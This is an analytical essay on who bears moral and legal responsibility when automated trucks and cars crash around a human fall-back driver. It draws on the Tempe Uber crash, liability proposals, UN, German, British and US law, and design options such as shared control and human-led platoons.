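The operator put her phone at the bottom of the centre console when she set off and spent much of the trip looking down at it. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

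A rough calculation supports this finding. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 45 mph it would have stopped in about 22 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. If an attentive driver took 1.5 seconds to react, she would have had to recognize the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop.

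She had a fair chance until a moment before that last second, and she lost it by looking at her phone. We judge a drunk driver the same way. He may be unable to brake in time when a child steps out, but we blame him for getting drunk.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

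Uber failed in several ways. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut its crews from two operators to one, according to Fortune, although competitors such as Cruise used two. It rarely checked the video it had of its operators at work. Its procedures required the lone operator to watch the road, report unusual events on a tablet, and hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. It's hard to imagine anyone doing that for a whole shift. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

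The criminal courts dealt only with the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) are more lenient towards the operator in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*. They apply tracking and tracing to the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes, and conclude that nobody had meaningful control in any of them. The drivers failed the tracing condition because research shows that people can't be expected to monitor automation attentively. The designers knew the system's limits, but failed the condition because they didn't see themselves as answerable for crashes.

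Both halves of that conclusion seem hasty. The research shows that people who try to watch get worse at it, but the Uber driver seems not to have made a sustained effort to watch, since by the NTSB's account her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Supervising the car on the same route dozens of times may well have led her to expect that nothing would happen, and the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That hardly excuses her, though it makes her lapse easier to understand and Uber more blameworthy for not guarding against it.

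The designers' refusal to see themselves as responsible may show that the system was badly controlled, but it can't reduce the blame they deserve. If it did, a company could escape responsibility by sincerely denying that it had any.

### The driver in the following truck

In a truck platoon, several trucks travel close together, and each following truck uses radio signals from the leader to match the leader's speed almost instantly. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel. Calvert and colleagues discuss gaps of 0.6 seconds, which is close to a human's basic reaction time and amounts to about 12 metres at 72 km/h. The following driver mostly sees the back of a trailer.

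They imagine a platoon of three trucks approaching roadworks that close its lane. The lead driver expects his automation to change lanes, realizes late that it won't, and swerves into the open lane himself. The swerve is too abrupt for the second truck's automation to copy, so the automation issues an immediate takeover request. The second driver has been monitoring as instructed, but he has 1.5 seconds, or about 30 metres, before the roadworks, and he crashes into them.

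A driver with average reactions probably could not have avoided this crash. The Papenburg drivers took an average of 0.73 seconds to touch the wheel, which would leave this driver 0.77 seconds to steer. With the truck and lane widths used earlier, he has to move about 3.15 metres sideways to clear the closed lane. That requires a sideways acceleration of at least 2 × 3.15 ÷ 0.77², or about 10.6 m/s² (1.1 g), but the illustrative loaded truck tips over at 0.5 g. If he instead brakes as hard as the federal standard requires of a new tractor, he hits the roadworks at about 57 km/h rather than 72 km/h.

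The driver had a duty to be ready and he was ready, but he could not have prevented the crash. Telling him to stay ready made him responsible without giving him any power. He also lacked meaningful control for the whole trip, although nobody would have noticed until something went wrong.

We held the Tempe operator to account for what she did before the last second because she was breaking the rule that made her useful. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the second driver, even though he knew about the roadworks and could have left the platoon earlier. He was following his instructions and had every reason to expect the lead truck to change lanes in good time. Leaving the platoon whenever the leader might make a mistake would defeat the purpose of platooning.

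So the lead driver and the designers must share the responsibility. The lead driver misjudged his own automation. The designers allowed a gap and a handover that no human could manage. If they knew this and relied on the following driver anyway, they deserve much more blame than the lead driver, who made one mistake under pressure.

A second imagined case in the same paper shows how an employer can blame drivers unfairly. A lead driver takes an unplanned exit on the way to a seaport. Some of the drivers behind him take back control and stay on the motorway, while others follow him and miss the delivery slot. The operations manager blames everyone who arrived late, reasoning that their colleagues had shown it was possible to stay on course. But some drivers may have noticed the exit sooner, so their success at short notice doesn't show that everyone had a fair chance to react.

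### Objections from consent and from plain carelessness

Fall-back drivers choose the job. An employer can say that it trained the driver, explained the risks and paid her to accept the duty, so she can't complain when it holds her to that agreement.

A driver who agrees to watch the road for pay and then watches a film has wronged both her employer and the public, and boredom is no excuse. But agreeing to a duty doesn't make a driver able to fulfil it. The second driver in the platoon would need more than 1.5 seconds whatever contract he signed. Training helps only if it makes drivers more able to cope. The employer and designer also usually know much more than the driver about how often the system fails and how much warning it gives, and her consent counts for less if they haven't told her.

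Another objection is that drivers deserve blame for some conduct, however badly their job is designed. This is true of driving drunk and of the Tempe operator's phone use. It isn't true of every lapse, because what counts as a lapse depends on the role. Watching a video breaks the central rule of a test driver's job, but a Level 3 driver may watch one if the law and her employer allow it. The equivalent lapse for her would be leaving her seat or making herself unable to hear the alarm. It helps to ask whether a driver who followed the rules would have avoided the crash. Such a driver probably would have in Tempe, but not in the platoon.

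Shared blame need not excuse anyone either. If two people carelessly leave a gate open, each can be fully to blame for the escaped horse. Uber's recklessness therefore doesn't lessen the operator's blame. Even if Uber proves that she was watching a video, it may still have to explain why it rarely checked.

These objections show that fall-back drivers sometimes deserve blame, which Elish doesn't deny, but they don't refute her more modest argument. Much of the unfairness in Tempe lies in how differently the law treated the operator and Uber, and that unfairness would remain even if the operator fully deserved her conviction. How statutes assign liability is a separate question from what people deserve.

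### What the driver is owed in return

An employer that asks someone to take responsibility for a machine should give her a real chance to meet that responsibility. Banks, Shaw and Large's review of research on cars, *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, argues that designers have a moral duty to consider how their systems affect the driver. It cites a warning that drivers could end up fully accountable for systems they have no control over.

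Under that duty, a designer should set a time budget that suits slow drivers as well as average ones. Where no human could respond in time, the truck must handle the failure itself. The system should not engage when it isn't ready. If it detects a possible hazard, it should alert the driver at once, even if this causes some false alarms. Uber's choice to give no alert for a full second did not help its operator. Too many false alarms would teach drivers to ignore the alerts, so the alerts need testing.

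The employer owes the driver an honest account of what the system can't do, and shifts short enough for her to stay attentive. It should also check that she is watching the road, early enough to correct her before someone gets hurt. Cameras that a company checks only after a crash mainly help it assign blame. A second person in the cab costs more, but the expense seems reasonable for a prototype that the company expects to fail.

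Both also owe her a fair investigation. Banks and colleagues criticize inquiries that examine each part of a vehicle separately, find that each worked as designed, and attribute whatever is left to human error. Following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, they argue that human error should be the starting point of an investigation. In Tucson, that would mean asking why the truck accepted the crew's mistake and why it still held a command from 2.7 miles back.

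Finally, the driver needs a way to refuse to drive an unsafe truck. If she reports that the steering wheel doesn't reliably switch off the automation, her employer should take the truck off the road until it is fixed. If the employer sends her out anyway and she crashes because the wheel fails to switch off the system, most of the blame belongs to whoever made that decision.

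## How laws divide responsibility between driver and system

When a truck crashes soon after a takeover request, a court may have to decide who was driving. Legislators wrote most traffic law for vehicles with one driver for the whole trip. A law for Level 3 has to specify when responsibility passes from the system to the human and what must happen first. Responsibility could pass when the chime sounds, when the driver touches the wheel, after a set number of seconds, or once a careful person would have taken over.

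The division of responsibility affects truck drivers differently from car owners. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, so in a civil case the haulage company and the manufacturer will mostly argue over which of them pays. The driver herself risks a criminal conviction, the loss of her commercial licence and dismissal.

Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 commentary by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, points out that an American court could hold the person in a Level 3 vehicle criminally liable for a crash under automation, whatever the owner's manual promised. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress about a company that was assuring customers they could play video games in its forthcoming car but would not commit to taking responsibility if the car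 crashed while they played.

### Treating the computer as a driver

Widen and Koopman want state legislatures to treat the automation as a driver. Their "computer driver" is a legal fiction, like treating a company as a person. Koopman's definition covers any computer with sustained control of the steering, which includes Levels 2 to 5. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) would let a court find the computer driver negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have shown in similar circumstances, and would hold the manufacturer responsible for that negligence.

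The victim could instead sue over a defective product. Suppose an automated truck runs a red light and does $15,000 of damage to a car. To prove a defect, the car's owner might need experts to examine the software, which could easily cost more than she would recover. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, she would only have to show that the truck ran the light, because a careful human would have stopped. Koopman would keep product liability as a last resort.

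In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, a summary of the proposal, Koopman (2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. A manufacturer therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its trucks crash less often than human drivers do, just as a court wouldn't accept twenty clean years as an excuse from a human who runs a red light. A company with safer trucks would still benefit, because half as many negligent crashes would mean about half as many claims to pay. The standard also doesn't demand superhuman driving, so a computer driver that hits a pedestrian isn't negligent if a careful human would have hit the pedestrian too.

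Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, give another reason, specific to the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law treats automation as equipment, replacing human drivers could move decisions about liability from the states to the federal government. Calling the automation a driver leaves those decisions with the states.

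### Four modes and the rules for changing between them

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) bases its rules on four operating modes instead of the SAE levels. Conventional mode is ordinary driving. In supervisory mode the computer steers while the human watches, as at Level 2. In autonomous mode the human doesn't have to watch, as at Levels 3 and 4. Testing mode is for prototypes, so it would cover the test drivers who hold nearly all of today's fall-back jobs in trucking.

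Three of their rules matter most to a fall-back driver:

- For part of the period after a takeover request, she cannot be guilty of contributory negligence, meaning that the law will not treat carelessness on her part as having helped to cause a crash.
- Even without a request, she must intervene when a person in her position would reasonably know that she needed to.
- Where the human supervises the computer, the vehicle needs effective driver monitoring. Koopman presents this as a protection against using the supervisor as a moral crumple zone.

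The monitoring rule is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a driver can crash while looking at the obstacle, as some did on Volvo's test track. If "effective" monitoring only means that the camera works, a driver supervising the system could still be blamed for such a crash.

### A crash at 3, 9 and 15 seconds

Suppose the truck on the Laredo run is in autonomous mode at 65 mph, and the driver is reading with her employer's permission. The truck detects a failing forward sensor and issues a takeover request. She doesn't respond, and the truck hits a car stopped in its lane. Suppose the state has adopted Widen and Koopman's rules with a protected period of 10 seconds, a figure taken here from the United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems.

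| Time of crash | Distance since the request | Can the driver be negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds after the request | 87 m | No |
| 9 seconds after | 262 m | No |
| 15 seconds after | 436 m | Yes, if she had no good reason for failing to respond |
| Silent failure, no request | None | Only if she should reasonably have known to intervene |

At 3 seconds the court only has to consider how the computer drove. If a careful human would have seen the stopped car and braked, the manufacturer is liable. If that car had swerved in and stopped too late for anyone to avoid it, neither she nor the computer driver was negligent.

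The same rule is harder to accept at 9 seconds, because most alert drivers could have taken over by then, and she may have heard the chime and decided to finish her page. The law still protects her, although her employer can discipline her.

A statute would also have to cover the driver who reacts quickly. Suppose she grabs the wheel after 2 seconds, before she has understood the scene, and steers into a van a second later. If her protection ended when she touched the wheel, she would have been legally safer doing nothing. The protection should last the full 10 seconds whether or not she has taken control, with an exception for deliberate recklessness.

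At 15 seconds the driver can be negligent, but she isn't necessarily. She may have taken over in a situation that nobody could have rescued, a possibility that Jurist's commentary raises even for a full 10-second warning. The manufacturer could also be liable. A careful human with failing eyesight would have slowed down long before, so if the truck was still doing 65 mph, its computer drove badly. Widen and Koopman want clear limits on the human's negligence partly so that manufacturers can't use her presence as a general defense against victims' claims.

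In the silent failure, the system issues no takeover request, so the driver's time to respond never begins. She is allowed to read, so nobody could reasonably expect her to notice a stopped car. She would have to act if a tyre burst, or if she happened to look up and see the car in plenty of time. This gives a driver a slight legal reason not to look up, although concern for her own safety should outweigh it.

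### Is a fixed number of seconds arbitrary?

Any exact figure for takeover time is somewhat arbitrary. Nothing about human reactions changes between 9.9 and 10.1 seconds, and 8 or 12 seconds would also be defensible. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but legislators accept this because drivers can know in advance whether they are obeying them. A fixed takeover time would give drivers the same certainty, and engineers could design for it. If the law instead allowed "a reasonable time", a jury would decide what was reasonable after the crash, knowing how it had ended.

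The protected period should be long enough for slow drivers, because making it too short is a worse mistake than making it too long. If it is too short, drivers take the blame for failing to do what they didn't have time to do, and they can't make themselves understand a scene any faster. A period that is too long makes manufacturers pay for some crashes that a quick driver could have prevented, but they can reduce that cost by making the truck slow down sooner. Ten seconds is not especially generous to slow drivers, since three of the 33 drivers in the Gothenburg experiment took at least that long to switch off the automation.

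A more serious worry is that a fixed figure could create the same moral crumple zone as in Elish's autopilot example. Widen and Koopman's rule guards against this as long as courts wait until the period ends to start asking whether the driver was at fault.

The protected period determines who is liable for a crash, but it does not give the driver more time to avoid one. If a stopped car is four seconds away, the driver has only four seconds to respond.

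### The United Nations rule

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets the conditions for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems. Its takeover request is called a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If she still doesn't respond, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights and stops, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins to stop, unless the vehicle or the system has a severe fault.

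When the system can foresee a limit, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the takeover demand early enough for the vehicle to stop in time even if nobody responds. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the demand must come about 200 metres ahead. At 90 km/h, the distance would be about 330 metres.

The 10 seconds is the shortest time the vehicle must wait for the driver to take over, though people often describe it as her deadline. The regulation covers vehicle approval, and each country decides for itself who is liable.

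Most people can perform the driver's duty under this rule. The system has to keep driving and avoiding collisions while it waits for her to respond. It also has to check that she is in her seat, belted and responsive, using signs such as eye closure. If she doesn't respond, the truck comes to a controlled stop instead of crashing immediately. Stopping in a lane is still dangerous, particularly for a truck in fast traffic.

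The UN forum responsible for the regulation extended it to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021. In 2022 it raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, but only for cars and light vans. Heavy trucks therefore appear to be limited to 60 km/h, which is fast enough for a traffic jam but too slow for open highways. This helps explain why nobody sells a Level 3 truck for long-haul work. Nobody sells one for traffic jams either, and the speed limit doesn't explain that.

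The forum has also been preparing a much wider regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. It relies on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, instead of detailed requirements for one function. National law will still govern liability, whatever the outcome of the vote.

### Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to permit highly automated driving. Someone who switches on such a system is still legally the driver, even while the system steers. She may turn her attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. She must take over "without delay" when the system requests it, or when she should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended.

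The German act does not specify how many seconds a driver has to take over. It requires the system to request a takeover with a sufficient reserve of time and the driver to respond "without delay", which in German law means without culpable hesitation. A driver who needs six seconds to put down a book and understand the road has arguably not hesitated culpably. Her duty therefore depends on how quickly she is able to respond, but she cannot know beforehand how long a court will allow.

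A burst tyre clearly counts as "obvious circumstances". A quiet drift towards the next lane does so much less clearly, and after DEKRA's test it would be hard to call such a drift obvious to someone who was reading.

German rules of proof favour victims over drivers. The vehicle's keeper (for a truck, usually the haulage company) must compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault. She would struggle to do this from memory, so the law requires the vehicle to record when control passed between her and the system and when the system requested a takeover.

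### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the roles of driver and system more sharply. A vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The person at the controls is then the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, regulators deal with the company that obtained its authorization.

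She keeps the duties that don't depend on steering, such as having insurance and, in a truck, making sure the load is secure. She must also stay fit to drive, because the vehicle may issue a transition demand. The authorization specifies how long she has to respond. During that time the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally, and be able to deal with the situation if she does nothing. Her immunity ends when she takes control or the time runs out.

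Of the laws compared here, the British one gives the driver the clearest duty. She isn't responsible for catching a failure that the system doesn't warn her about, because a vehicle that relies on her to do so shouldn't have been authorized. The law also lets the time allowed for taking over differ between a car and a loaded truck, which partly answers the complaint that such time limits are arbitrary. Much still depends on whether regulators choose a period long enough for slow drivers. The British government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so truck drivers can't yet rely on these rules.

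The act requires authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to Widen and Koopman's standard for the automation.

### The United States

In 2023, FMCSA saw no need to revise its rules for Levels 0 to 3, because a licensed human must be behind the wheel and ready to take over, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety*. Its proposals concerned Levels 4 and 5.

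This position treats a driver who is steering and one who is waiting for an alert as if they had the same job. Whether a person can be "ready" depends on how much warning the truck gives, and the position doesn't set a minimum. As of 2023, no American jurisdiction had adopted the UN's 10-second minimum, according to a commentary in Jurist. Federal rules also forbid truck drivers to text or hold a phone while driving and appear to make no exception for automation, so a Level 3 driver might be bored from not steering but still not be free to do those things.

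FMCSA planned to publish a proposed rule on automated trucks in August 2026. Lockridge reported that it had not done so when the Department of Transportation released its automated-vehicle strategy on 3 September. In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal as forthcoming.

The BUILD America 250 Act, which would require a fall-back driver in the seat of a Level 3 truck, has also stalled. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress will probably extend the existing highway law instead, and the new Congress that meets in January 2027 may start over.

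The bill is still the best guide to what Congress might do. At Levels 4 and 5, it would give the manufacturer a human driver's usual duties for moment-to-moment driving. This resembles Widen and Koopman's computer driver, but FreightWaves points out that the bill expressly leaves negligence, comparative fault and product liability to the courts. For Level 3, the bill would write SAE's technical definitions into federal law. According to Peters and colleagues, it would also stop the department from exempting fall-back drivers from any of the existing standards for commercial drivers. Fall-back drivers would therefore still need a licence and have a full set of duties, without any guaranteed time to carry them out.

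### Laws that would keep a human on board

Some states have considered requiring a human operator in every heavy automated truck, including those designed to drive without one. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024 with the support of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's regulators already had enough authority. Kentucky allowed driverless vehicles in 2024 but required a human in those over 62,000 pounds until 31 July 2026.

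The Teamsters argue that an 80,000-pound truck is too dangerous to run on unproven software without a trained person on board, and that driverless trucks threaten well-paid jobs. Individual drivers have made similar appeals, including one who urged Congress to keep drivers in automated trucks (Overdrive, *Trucker to Congress*, 2026).

The industry replies that the mandates remove the main benefit of automation at a time when drivers are scarce. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from Rep. Fong's office, cites a shortage of 80,000 drivers in 2021 and a projected 160,000 by 2030. *BUILD America 250 Act*, an industry opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that automated vehicles have driven more than 360 million miles on U.S. public roads.

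Both figures are weak evidence here. The driver shortage may be a shortage of people willing to accept the pay and conditions that Viscelli describes. The mileage total covers automated vehicles of all kinds, so it doesn't show how safely a loaded tractor-trailer drives itself.

Federal law has not settled the dispute. Representative Fong's office says his provisions would establish a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers at Levels 4 and 5, but *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the bill's power to override state law as narrow. FreightWaves likewise describes a process for reviewing state laws rather than an immediate override. Without the bill, states keep their authority over licensing and traffic law, and the Department of Transportation says it would rather encourage states to agree than override their laws.

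The Teamsters' safety argument is strongest while a truck is new, because even a person who catches only half of its critical failures prevents a good deal of harm. But a mandate that only requires a human in the seat doesn't specify what she must do there. If she has to watch the road in a truck that almost never fails, the law has given her the kind of monitoring job that people do worst, and has probably made her responsible for it.

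A mandate can avoid this problem by giving the person on board work that doesn't depend on catching a failure within seconds. The BUILD America bill would require a human on board when an automated truck carries placarded hazardous materials. After a crash, that person could tell firefighters what is in the tank and keep bystanders away. A trained person can do this no matter how long the truck has been driving itself.

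## Keeping the driver at work while the truck helps

A driver who has to be in the cab can do more than wait for the automation to fail. She could drive while the automation guards against her mistakes, steer together with it, take over only where she has time to do so without hurrying, or drive the first truck of a convoy. If none of these is practical, her employer can leave the job as it is and try to keep her alert.

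### When the automation is the backup

With automatic emergency braking, the computer is the fall-back instead of the driver. The driver steers and controls the speed all day while sensors track the traffic ahead. If the truck closes too fast on something, the system sounds a warning, and if she doesn't respond, it brakes. The critics' premise that people attend poorly to rare events matters much less here, because years without an emergency don't impair a computer's monitoring as they do a person's. Driving all day also maintains the driver's skills.

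The evidence for this design comes from real trucks. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates*, by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared crash rates on limited-access highways from 2017 to 2019. It covered about 2,000 crashes over two billion miles at 62 carriers, according to AutoVision News. Trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes per mile than trucks with no such system, and 44% fewer rear-end crashes. Trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer crashes and 41% fewer rear-end crashes, according to Land Line's *Can front crash prevention systems reduce truck rear-end crashes?*, which adds that the owner-operators' association had concerns about the study's accuracy. The equipment may not explain the whole difference, since carriers that buy it may also train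 their drivers better.

Teoh told FleetOwner that these systems are relevant to 20,000 to 30,000 large-truck crashes a year. They would prevent a much smaller share of the deaths. Large-truck crashes killed 4,136 people in the United States in 2018, but only 119 of them died when a truck rear-ended a passenger vehicle. Heavy Duty Trucking notes that the European Union has nevertheless required emergency braking on most new heavy trucks since November 2013.

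IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* calls it unexpected that warnings did about as well as braking in trucks, because braking does much better in cars. IIHS suggests that the reason may be differences in who drives trucks and how they drive them. Stopping distance may also contribute. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives an example in which the brakes come on 0.8 seconds before a collision. At that point, a truck travelling at 90 km/h would be 20 metres from a stationary car. If it braked as hard as the US federal standard requires, it would still hit the car at about 75 km/h. A loaded truck therefore needs the earlier warning, which a driver who is already driving can act on.

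### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Haptic shared control acts continuously, unlike emergency braking, which acts for a few seconds. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, and a motor applies a gentle force that guides the driver's hands along the path the automation would take. She can follow it or push harder to steer elsewhere, without switching the system off. If the truck on the Laredo run misread the lane closure, its driver would already be steering when the cones appeared and would only have to overcome the motor's gentle force.

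De Winter and colleagues published a debate, which they had performed for students for ten years, about whether drivers and automation should share control or trade it. Control is "traded" when the human and the automation take turns, as with a fall-back driver, and "shared" when both do the same task at once. Abbink argues for sharing, de Winter argues for trading, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter. All three discuss cars, and most of their evidence comes from simulators.

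Abbink blames trading control for lost attention, faded skills and misplaced trust. He grants that it works in aviation, but airlines select, train and pair their pilots, who usually have far more time to respond than a driver does. A driver who shares control constantly feels what the automation is doing and learns where it is weak, much as a rider gets to know a horse. She stays in the control loop, so she doesn't have to get back into it. Abbink cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, but every driver who had been using full automation ran off the road.

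De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is very rare, and that sharing control achieves little the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. That difference would hardly matter to a truck with 60 centimetres to spare on each side. The drivers also went faster with guidance (113 km/h against 106 km/h), which offset some of its safety benefit. If the driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, it steers against her until she gives in or turns it off.

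De Winter's best figures come from another simulator experiment, in which Bhardwaj and colleagues had people swerve around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He then expects the following number of collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
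| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

On these figures, the driver spoils good swerves far more often than she corrects bad ones. De Winter calculates that automation alone would still do better than automation and driver together, even if it got a quarter of all emergencies wrong.

However, "automation alone" in this experiment meant that the driver's wheel was disconnected, so nobody was waiting to take over. The result supports automation as an emergency backup but has little bearing on the fall-back role. Flemisch's drivers did have to take over, and they failed. De Winter may therefore be right about emergencies that a computer can handle, while Abbink may be right about failures of the computer. Neither experiment used a truck, which could tip over in a swerve that would not tip a car.

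Petermeijer thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complicated the road is. On simple roads the automation can give plenty of notice, so trading works well, provided the vehicle can also bring itself to safety. Where the automation's limits are hard to foresee, sharing is better because the driver can correct a mistake at once. In a crowded city centre she should drive manually. He calls this a hypothesis, but if it is right, trading suits most interstate freight. Abbink thinks trading is the best arrangement, but only once manufacturers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on. He objects to trading in which the driver stays responsible for sudden failures, which closely describes a test driver's job.

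Sharing control most undermines the premise that drivers have too little time to recover control, because they never give it up. Its effect on attention is less certain. Petermeijer warns that a driver could hold the wheel while thinking about something else, but finds little evidence either way. On Volvo's test track, holding the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed, but the automation was doing the steering. Saxby's finding that only passive fatigue impaired emergency reactions gives Abbink some indirect support, since a driver who shares control keeps steering. But she has to do so for 11 hours, so she can't rest or do paperwork.

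### Handovers where nobody has to hurry

A company could also keep trading control but plan every handover. *Submission to NTC* (Haines, 2019), an opinion that the head of an Australian company sent to the country's transport regulator, proposes a strict version for cars. Either a person steers or the system has full control with nobody supervising it. The system may hand back control only through a managed process that confirms the person is driving. If there is any doubt about the person's capacity to drive, the car stops safely by itself. The system must handle any emergency before then.

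The planning for a truck would start with a place to stop. Suppose the automation can't drive beyond a certain exit and there is a rest area a few kilometres before it. The truck issues its takeover request 4.5 kilometres before the rest area, or three minutes at 90 km/h. The driver puts away her tablet, moves her seat forward and watches the traffic for a while before she takes the wheel. If she is asleep, the truck pulls into the rest area and parks.

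This removes the time pressure and most of the unfair blame. Zhang's truck drivers needed only seconds, so three minutes should be ample for anyone awake. The remaining concern is how well they drive afterwards. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 laboratory experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane on target and then went without practice for up to two years. Those who had been away for a year or two were worse for roughly the first 15 minutes and then recovered. A fall-back driver would lose much less skill between shifts, but the result is still a reason to put the handover on an easy stretch of interstate instead of at the top of a ramp into city traffic. Other research they cite suggests that people forget step-by-step procedures faster than steering skills. Drivers should therefore also rehearse the handover procedure, especially since two of the drivers at Gothenburg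 got the buttons wrong on their first try.

Planned handovers don't cover unexpected events, such as the police closing the road north of Austin. The truck then has to stop without help, and a truck that can always do this is a Level 4 truck. So planned handovers solve the problem of the fall-back driver only if the truck doesn't need one. The driver is still useful, because once the truck has stopped on the shoulder she can take as long as she needs to wake up, look around and drive it past the closure. But the shoulder is not a safe place to wait, so a design that often stops there would replace the danger of a rushed takeover with a different one.

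### One driver leading several trucks

In *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (March 2026), Lu, Li and other engineers at the University of New Brunswick in Canada propose that a professional driver in the first truck lead a platoon of automated trucks. The driver chooses the lane and speed and decides whether a road is fit to use, while the trucks behind handle steering and spacing.

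The leader stays attentive because she is driving, and if the following trucks have nobody in them, no following driver has to regain attention and take the wheel with only 1.5 seconds to respond. This depends on the leader actually driving, but the paper sometimes describes the lead truck as being under human supervision. If she only supervises an automated lead truck, she is a fall-back driver again, with several trucks behind her.

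Lu and colleagues argue that a human driver leading a platoon of automated trucks can make sense of things that are hard to program, such as informal traffic behaviour, a temporary gravel road or the texture of snow. On remote northern routes, the driver would also be close by if something went wrong. Following is easier for an automated truck than driving alone, so developers could use platoons to train and test trucks that will later drive by themselves. Lu and colleagues also think the public would accept automated trucks more readily behind a human driver.

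One paper argues that trucking needs automation, using 53 serious truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026, collected from official investigations and news reports. It attributes 31 of them (58.5%) to truck drivers and 13 (24.5%) to people in other vehicles. Mechanical failure and bad weather each account for less than 10%.

These crashes are weak support for a human leader. If truck drivers cause most serious crashes, the obvious conclusion is to have fewer of them, and a platoon keeps one in the lead truck, where her mistakes affect every truck behind her. Several of the crashes count especially against the argument about snow. In Michigan in January 2025, for example, a truck driver lost control on an icy road and crossed into oncoming traffic. The paper classes that crash under inexperience and poor judgment.

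The crash count has other problems. News outlets mostly report spectacular crashes, so the 53 are not a fair sample. Some of the classifications also look doubtful. The paper gives a rollover in British Columbia as an example of illegal overtaking, but the headline of the report it cites mentions brake failure. The count also does not show how many miles human drivers covered safely. A useful comparison would use crash rates per mile for human-led platoons, driverless trucks and ordinary trucks on similar roads, but the paper does not compare these rates.

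The practical arguments are better, especially the one about remote roads. If a follower breaks down 200 kilometres from the nearest town, it helps to have a trained person at the head of the convoy. But the empty followers still need much of the equipment and software of a driverless truck, because when a car cuts in or the radio link drops, each has to keep itself safe at least until it has stopped.

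### Keeping a watcher alert

These designs don't yet help test drivers, who still have to watch the road. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, tries to keep its test drivers awake. The framework was written for cars and has twenty countermeasures, many of which Waymo says it also uses in truck testing.

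In 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still a Google project, it let Google employees from outside the project supervise a prototype on freeways after two hours of training. They knew that cameras were recording them, but every one of them was clearly inattentive at some point, and some fell asleep. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes.

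A longer session gives people more time for a careless lapse, so those figures may make the case for short shifts look stronger than it is. Suppose the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45. If people were equally likely to lapse in every minute, lapses in 11% of short sessions would imply lapses in 1 − 0.89^4.5, or about 41%, of long ones. The actual 66% would then mean that people did get worse as they went on, though by less than the raw figures suggest. If the long sessions averaged 90 minutes, the constant rate would explain nearly all of the difference. Either way, a shift short enough to prevent most lapses would be far too short for a truck with one driver.

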